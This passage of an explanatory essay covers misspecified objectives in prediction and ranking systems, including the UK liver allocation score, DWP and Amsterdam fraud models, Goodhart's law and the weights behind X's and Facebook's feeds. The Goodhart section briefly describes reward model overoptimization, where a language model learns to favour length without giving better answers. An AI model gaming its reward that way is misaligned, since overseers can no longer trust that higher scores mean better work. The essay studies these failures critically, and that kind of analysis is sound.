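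The American hospitals wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and they also assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. A better measure of illness would not fix that assumption, which can be wrong because some very ill people gain little from extra care. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that systems can predict accurately and still fail to improve people's lives. They want designers and evaluators to consider how predictions change decisions and what those decisions then achieve.

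The UK's scheme for allocating donor livers tries to estimate the benefit of a transplant directly. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's official policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set out in 2013 to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended giving each liver to the patient who would gain the most from it, and the scheme started in March 2018.

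The Transplant Benefit Score now determines the order of offers for many livers from adults who die in hospital after losing all brain function. Patients in the most urgent categories come first. If none of them takes the liver, a computer randomly selects one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of selecting the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by score. The other list is for people with less typical conditions, who are ranked by waiting time. For livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, the transplant centre chooses the patient.

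The score combines 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and tumour size, with 6 about the donor. From these, a statistical model estimates the patient's chance of being alive on each future day, with and without the liver. Adding up the chances gives the expected number of days alive. The score counts only the first five years, or 1,826 days, so it is

Σ *S*₁(*t*) − Σ *S*₀(*t*), for *t* = 1 to 1,826,

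where *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive on day *t* with the transplant and *S*₀(*t*) the chance without it.

The five-year limit has a large effect on young patients. Here are two invented patients whose survival, for simplicity, is certain:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with the liver | 35 | 12 |
| Years of life without it | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Full gain | 32.6 | 11.3 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 | 5 − 0.7 = 4.3 |

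The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years, but the older one gets the liver because the limit removes 92 per cent of the younger patient's gain and only 62 per cent of the older patient's.

Because the formula is public, researchers could apply it to patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combining their records with representative synthetic data. They published the results in 2024. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to be eligible for the waiting list. The median results, in days, were:

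| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two figures for survival after a transplant are almost identical because both are close to the five-year maximum. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and hardly at all on whether they would live another 10 years or 40 with one.

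The model's predictions of survival without a transplant are the other source of the age gap. It predicted that younger patients would survive more than three times as long without one as older patients, although the age groups did not differ on three standard measures of liver disease severity. The prediction may be right, since older people may be less able to withstand the same degree of illness. But it is difficult to check because, as Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) point out, records contain an outcome only for the action that somebody took, and nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the operation. If doctors used to operate first on the sickest young people, for example, the young patients left in the waiting-list data could make young people as a group look healthier than they were.

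In the Edinburgh analysis, some older patients scored high enough that they would probably be offered a transplant, even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for one. Many younger patients needed to be severely ill to reach the same score. The American system and Eurotransplant, which covers several European countries, did not prioritise patients by age.

### The case for the liver score

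Supporters can reply that the scheme does part of what the working group wanted. After it began, more livers went to older patients, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups, and short-term deaths on the list fell. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) cite early evidence that survival after transplant stayed about the same and conclude that the scheme produced a net benefit.

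Later data are less clear. In the years before the scheme, between 10 and 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). Under the scheme, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. These figures include the pandemic, when centres had to close or suspend patients, so they can't be used to isolate the score's effect. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

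The five-year limit also has a practical justification, because statisticians can estimate survival only from the records they have, and a prediction for the next 35 years would be far less certain than one for the next five. Removing the limit would be controversial, because it would move most 65-year-olds behind most 30-year-olds. Better data cannot settle the ethical question of how to compare a long gain for one person with a more urgent need in another. But the limit conflicts with the second part of the working group's aim, because a score that stops at five years cannot maximise total survival.

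The scheme is still in use. NHS statisticians updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Both changes affected the predictions, but the policy in force since October 2025 still defines benefit as expected survival with the liver minus expected survival without a transplant.

### The UK welfare department's fraud model

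Critics of the liver scheme can see what its score measures. The public knows much less about a model used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the UK's benefits system. Applicants for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model scores these requests, and staff decide whether to pay the ones it marks as high-risk.

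DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description published in December 2025, states that the model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent. But it describes the target variable only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds all details of the training data. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that, according to the National Audit Office (which audits government spending), the department trained the model on past claimant data and fraud referrals, and used it to flag claims that could contain "fraud and error".

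Fraud requires dishonesty, so a claimant who misunderstands a question about savings may make an incorrect claim without committing fraud. If the label includes such cases, the model partly learns to recognise people who find the system confusing. Suppose 30 per cent of the incorrect requests in the training data were dishonest and the rest were mistakes. A calibrated score of 0.3 would then mean a 30 per cent chance that the request was incorrect, but on average only a 9 per cent chance that it was fraudulent.

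The department's evaluation has the same weakness. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, treats a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused to pay. By this measure, the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random sampling. But staff might refuse a request because of an honest mistake or a missing document, so the result could equally mean that the model is good at finding requests that staff turn down.

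The assessment compares how often the model refers each group with how often staff then refuse that group's requests. If both rates are higher for a group, the department takes this as a sign that the model is working well. But suppose people with a long-term illness find it harder to produce documents on time, and staff refuse them for that reason. A model trained on those refusals would refer them more often, staff would refuse more of them, and the department would count the result as a success.

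The test found that the model was more likely to refer foreign nationals than UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to refuse them after a referral. The model also made more referrals for some age groups than for people aged 35 to 44, but a smaller share of those referrals led to a refusal. The department said it would retrain the model. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department had enough data to examine. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. That analysis became public only after a freedom of information request. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also concluded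 that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning.

The department sends staff a random sample of requests along with the high-risk ones, without telling them which are which, a safeguard that many fraud models lack. This reduces the risk that the model repeats past decisions about whom to investigate, as may have happened in Rotterdam. But the random sample cannot show whether the people staff refused were dishonest.

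The consequences are milder than in the liver scheme. A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the main claim. When staff approve a high-risk request, the median delay is one day. According to the assessment, the model helped to more than halve fraud in advances, but the direct savings are small. The department's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department pays out about £800 million in advances every year.

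In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which gave none of these figures and said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true of the advances model, which sends requests to staff who decide on payment.

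A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. These reviews are meant to find claims that are incorrect for any reason, so past errors would be a sensible label. That label would become misleading if staff began to treat a high score as evidence of dishonesty.

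## What happens when a system optimises an objective that leaves things out?

A hospital's cost model scores patients, and people then decide what to do with the scores. Some narrow AI systems choose actions themselves and learn from the results. A social media feed picks posts for each user, records which ones get a reaction, and uses that record to pick the next posts. Online shops choose product recommendations in a similar way.

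An incomplete objective is more dangerous when the system learns from the results of its own decisions. If a feed's objective counts replies, the feed will show more of whatever gets replies. Writers notice which posts spread and write more like them. Readers follow accounts they find through the feed, and may keep seeing them even if the company changes the formula. A model trained once on a poor label keeps making the same kind of mistake, but a feed's mistakes can grow because it can change the behaviour it learns from.

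### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways this can happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

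In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so choosing people by their scores partly selects for luck. Houston's value-added scores reflected chance as well as teaching. The lowest-scoring teachers in a given year would have included many who were unlucky, and replacing them would have improved teaching less than you would expect from their scores. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest version to deal with, because statisticians can estimate how much of an extreme score is luck.

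Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. When a friend shares a post, that is some evidence that it is worth seeing. But according to internal Facebook research made public in 2021, people who saw a post through a share of a share were about four times as likely to be looking at misinformation as people who saw a typical photo or link. A feed that favours the posts with the longest chains of sharing will select unusual posts, for which sharing is a much worse guide to quality.

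Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Close friends comment on each other's Facebook posts because they are close, but a feed that increases comments by getting strangers to argue does not bring them closer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer may learn to favour length, and optimising its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

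In adversarial Goodhart, people who know the measure exploit it. X, formerly Twitter, gives posts credit for the replies they are likely to get, and PiunikaWeb (2026) advises users to leave "hooks" that make people want to answer. X has responded with labels for posts that fish for replies. Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026) that, according to X's published code, labelled posts lose their credit for predicted replies, but one switch is missing from the code, so outsiders cannot confirm that the penalty is active.

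How much harm a faulty proxy does depends partly on how large its rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models this with

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *ξ* the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, which makes very large ones extremely rare, Goodhart's law is weak, and choosing high values of *M* still tends to help. But if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the highest values of *M*.

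For example, suppose a feed ranks 10,000 posts by a measure of their value. Their true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The measure equals the true value, except that ten randomly chosen posts get 20 extra points because they make people furious. Those ten posts will rank highest, but their true values will average about 0, while those of the next ten will average more than 3. A feed that shows only the top ten will therefore do no better than one that picks at random, even though the measure is exactly right for 99.9 per cent of posts.

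### Why omitted goods tend to disappear

An objective can also do harm by leaving something out, even if it measures everything it includes perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about such objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several things and is better off with more of any of them. All of them draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a system an objective that counts only some of these things, and the system optimises it as far as it can.

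In a simple example, a platform divides 10 units of its users' attention between posts that provoke a reaction (*a*) and posts that inform people (*b*). The true value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. The objective includes only √*a*.

| *a* | *b* | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
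| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) raises both the objective and the true value. Moving on to (10, 0) raises the objective from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of that fall comes in the last step, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), which adds 0.16 to the objective and loses 1.00 in information. Someone who watched only the objective would see improvement throughout.

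In this example the true value cannot fall below 3.16, because *b* cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where the loss has no such limit. It also requires that a large enough change to the world in any direction be either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted good be able to fall far enough to do serious harm, as relations between users might if indifference turned into harassment. Under these conditions, the system will eventually push the true value below any given level if the omitted good can fall low enough. This holds for any incomplete objective that always rises with the things it counts.

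The researchers illustrate this with content recommendation. A designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two in the objective. As the system optimises that objective, the total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. They found the same eventual loss whichever two of the four goods the objective included.

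The result depends on assumptions that real systems often violate. If the platform in the table starts at (2, 8) and stops anywhere before (8, 2), it ends up better off than it began. The omitted good may also rise with the measured one. Faster page loads could bring more reactions and help people find information, at least until the platform runs out of such improvements. If some attention is unused, the platform can protect the omitted good by holding it constant. Starting from (2, 5), with three units spare, it could raise *a* to 5 without reducing *b* and reach the best possible outcome.

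People can also change the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a limited objective can keep improving things if it always counts the goods that currently add the most value for the resources they use. A platform that could count only one good at a time should count *a* at (2, 8) and *b* at (8, 2). But the system must not waste resources or change things faster than people can react, and someone has to notice when the omitted good becomes scarce, which is difficult if nobody measures that good.

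### How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

Social media companies change their objectives often, and some of them publish parts of the formula. A ranking model predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on seeing a post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

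xAI, which publishes the code for X's "For you" feed, describes the final score in this way. X released a large update to the code in August 2026, as Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reported. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about that release, the model makes about 60 predictions for each post. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

Suppose a user follows two accounts. One posts a holiday photo and the other a political provocation. With invented probabilities, and ignoring the other predictions, the scores would be:

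| | Weight | Holiday photo | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of a report | −234 | 0% | 0.02% |
| Score | | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The provocation ranks higher, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. If the chance of a report were 0.1 per cent, the provocation would score 0.09 and rank below the photo. The photo would also rank higher if the user and its author followed each other, because X then raises the weight on replies to 20, which gives the photo a score of 0.35.

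Each of these weights multiplies the predicted chance that one particular user will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Many people misread the weights when X published them, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure obtained by dividing 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight. A higher weight also does not necessarily mean that the company values an action more. According to X's code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, because a rare action would otherwise have almost no effect on the score.

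The weights change often. In Twitter's 2023 code, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like; by August 2026 the ratio was 10. Mick reports that between August and December 2026 the weight on a "not interested" click went from −43.2 to −55.72. An audit of the formula could be out of date within weeks. The formula is only part of the system. After the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that models learn how to rank tweets from data on past engagement, and that Twitter had published neither the models nor the data. An outsider can see that replies count for a lot, but not which posts the model predicts people will reply to.

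### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about can improve well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The change appeared to be an attempt to replace a poor proxy with a better one.

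The company still had to turn "meaningful" into numbers. Drawing on documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an emoji reaction or a plain reshare counted for as much as five likes, and a significant comment for as much as 30. A long, angry argument could therefore score very well.

Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. They found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had changed what they published. One Polish party's staff estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

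These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff knew and feared, but weaker evidence of how large the effects were. The parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own choices, and nobody could compare Poland with an identical country whose feeds had not changed. Facebook replied that divisions in society long predate its ranking changes and that any algorithm can promote some objectionable content. It also reduced the influence of predicted reshares on the ranking of posts about politics and health, and in September 2020 cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

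### Do people want the posts they react to?

The usual defence of engagement ranking is that people react to what interests them, so a feed that predicts their reactions gives them what they want. Twitter said in a post on the TensorFlow blog (2019) that both its data and its user surveys showed people were more satisfied when the best tweets came first. It said relevance included how likely a tweet was to encourage healthy conversation.

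*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence without Twitter's help. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each participant about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

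The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
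| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's claim about satisfaction and its critics' complaint can both be right. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Ranking also increased the anger expressed in political tweets by 0.75 standard deviations.

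Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the ranked feed. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents. An objective based on what a user wants can leave out what is good for other people. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

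The study has limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, while Twitter could draw on far more. The study also captured a single moment, so it could not measure how ranking changes what people write or whom they follow.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's choices with users' broader values. The researchers recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024 and asked how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and independence. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed, then checked which of these posts X was more likely to put in the ranked feed.

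The posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, although the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat study.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted usually fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. X gives predicted replies a high weight, so a user who argues with a post may see more like it and argue again. This feedback loop is plausible, but the researchers did not test it experimentally. They had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few were replies.

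### Does ranking change what people believe?

A feed can show people unwelcome posts without changing their politics. The largest experiments on this question took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change. The chronological feeds contained more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts.

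Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that the company's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. But moving a few users to another feed does not change what everyone else posts. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have shown less misinformation than usual.

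*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. In summer 2023, the researchers paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, and 4,965 people finished the study. About three-quarters of them had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

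Turning the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which agrees with the Meta result. Turning it on moved people's views in a conservative direction. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

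Part of the explanation seems to be whom people follow. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. People can keep seeing posts from such accounts after they turn ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. An experiment that only turns ranking off could therefore miss an effect that began years earlier.

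However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe, such as wanting more control, which could also explain why only one switch had an effect. A shift in opinion is also not evidence of a misspecified objective, because calling it an error requires first saying what effect, if any, the feed was supposed to have on politics.

A third experiment changed the ranking itself. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded. For about a week, it moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. The Decoder reports that 1,256 Americans took part during the 2024 election campaign. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other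 party, and those who saw more felt colder. According to the researchers, these feelings shifted by about as much as they normally do in the United States over three years.

This result is compatible with the null results because the extension targeted hostile posts directly, while switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. The experiment was too short to show how long the change lasts, but it does show that a company could reduce hostility by changing the ranking, even if people kept writing the same posts.

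### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

A feed that harms people may have a misspecified objective, or it may be working as the company intended. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the platforms' goal as keeping users entertained so that they see more advertising. If a feed achieves this by making users angry, the company may have got what it wanted, and the problem is then a conflict of interest between the company and other people.

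One way to tell the two apart is to see what the company does when it learns about the harm. Removing the weight on Facebook's "angry" reaction reduced harmful content with no apparent drop in activity, so the old weight looks like a mistake. But the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that, according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend another correction if it significantly reduced the company's measure of meaningful interactions. Facebook's researchers had told managers about the harm, and the managers still had to choose between reducing it and keeping the measure high.

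Engagement ranking probably involves both problems. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. If so, a company that relies only on clicks may be failing by its own standards. But surveys will not remove the conflict over posts that users enjoy but that harm other people.

Rent-pricing software is a clearer example of a conflict. Landlords in the United States use software from RealPage that recommends a rent for each flat. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and lets 95 of them at $1,500 a month, collecting $142,500. If she alone raises the rent to $1,600, some tenants go elsewhere and she lets only 87, collecting $139,200. If competing landlords raise their rents too, she lets 92 and collects $147,200. Software that guides all of them to the higher rent fully meets its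 objective. The landlords' gains come from the tenants' losses, so a more accurate model of rental income would not help the tenants.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents and so reduced competition. RealPage denied breaking the law and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Among other restrictions, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. The software could still optimise for each landlord's revenue.

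## Why is it hard to write down the right objective?

Some objectives are wrong because an organisation was careless or had something to gain. But even a very careful organisation with the public interest in mind can fail to write down what it wants. It may be unable to measure its goal, or its goals may conflict. Nobody can foresee every situation the system will meet, and the people affected may disagree about what the goal should be. Amsterdam ran into all four problems when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

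### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people but reject a larger share of those it investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than its own staff. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

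The city's analysts trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its staff could interpret this subjectively. As in Rotterdam, the model could learn any bias in their decisions. More than half of the training records were labelled investigation worthy, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

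In other respects the design followed the usual advice. The analysts chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so people can see how each one affects the score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The analysts left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

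The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee representing welfare recipients, did not. Its objections persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. The council still called for the experiment to end in March 2022, arguing that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

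The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. It chose to compare each group's false positive share, which is the fraction of all people in the group whom the model wrongly flags. A needless investigation is a burden, and the city wanted that burden to fall equally on each group.

The first model failed this test. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found a different bias, towards wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

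The analysts then reweighted the training data. A record's weight determines how much an error on that record adds to the training loss. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the rest. For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western records carry the label. With a weight of 5/6 on each of those and 5/4 on each of the other 40, the group counts as 50 records with the label and 50 without. Training then produces a weaker link between suspicion and anything that non-Western applicants have in common.

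After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked for this. Its internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

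In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences, and the bias reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

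A plausible explanation for the extra investigations is that investigation-worthy cases were so common in the training data that the scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off would have helped. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of 800 men and 18.3 per cent of 800 women, the rate for women would have been 22 per cent higher. A gap that large would arise about 8 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

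The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

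### Goals that nobody can measure

Labels like "investigation worthy" are common because organisations often have no record of what they care about. The data scientists Guerdan interviewed were flexible about whether a label captured the right idea, but some set firm minimums for predictive performance. One used a minimum AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A minimum is easy to set for a single number like this, but judging whether a label is valid requires weighing several kinds of evidence.

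The same data scientist wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new university students, which schools don't record. The data scientist instead predicted each student's grades from test scores and treated lower grades than expected as a sign of poor work ethic. This had some support, since the students the model picked out were more willing to copy homework, and its predictions matched who later stayed and graduated. But illness or a part-time job can also lower grades, and a university that treated those students as lazy would give them the wrong help.

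A borrowed measure can fail in ways that are hard to predict. One team built software to mark essays from one to six and judged it by the most prominent accuracy measure in the research literature. The version that scored best on that measure almost never gave a six. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get one, and the team had to adopt a different measure.

Another team built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results well, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team could not have discovered this problem by measuring accuracy on the existing records. They found no remedy and abandoned the project. Guerdan's fifteen interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so we cannot tell from the study how often teams make either choice.

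### Goals that conflict

Even with a perfect label, Amsterdam would have had to choose between different kinds of equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
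| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken.

These measures are linked by arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who are truly positive, here meaning that their applications were investigation-worthy. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of those people whom the model flags. Out of *N* applicants, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones gives FDR/(1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate. Rearranging,

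FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR.

The published figures imply that *p* was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, with true positive rates of about 44 and 59 per cent. Putting the unrounded values into the formula gives:

Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

These match the false positive rates in the table. Now suppose the city had given non-Dutch applicants the same false discovery rate and true positive rate as Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate would have been 1.482 × 0.656 × 0.444, or about 43 per cent, almost as high as before. If the city had instead given both groups the Dutch false positive rate and true positive rate, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen to 28 per cent, against 40 per cent for Dutch applicants. As long as *p* differs between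 the groups and the model makes mistakes, at least one of these three rates must differ too.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, and defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups, its error rates could not also be equal across the groups.

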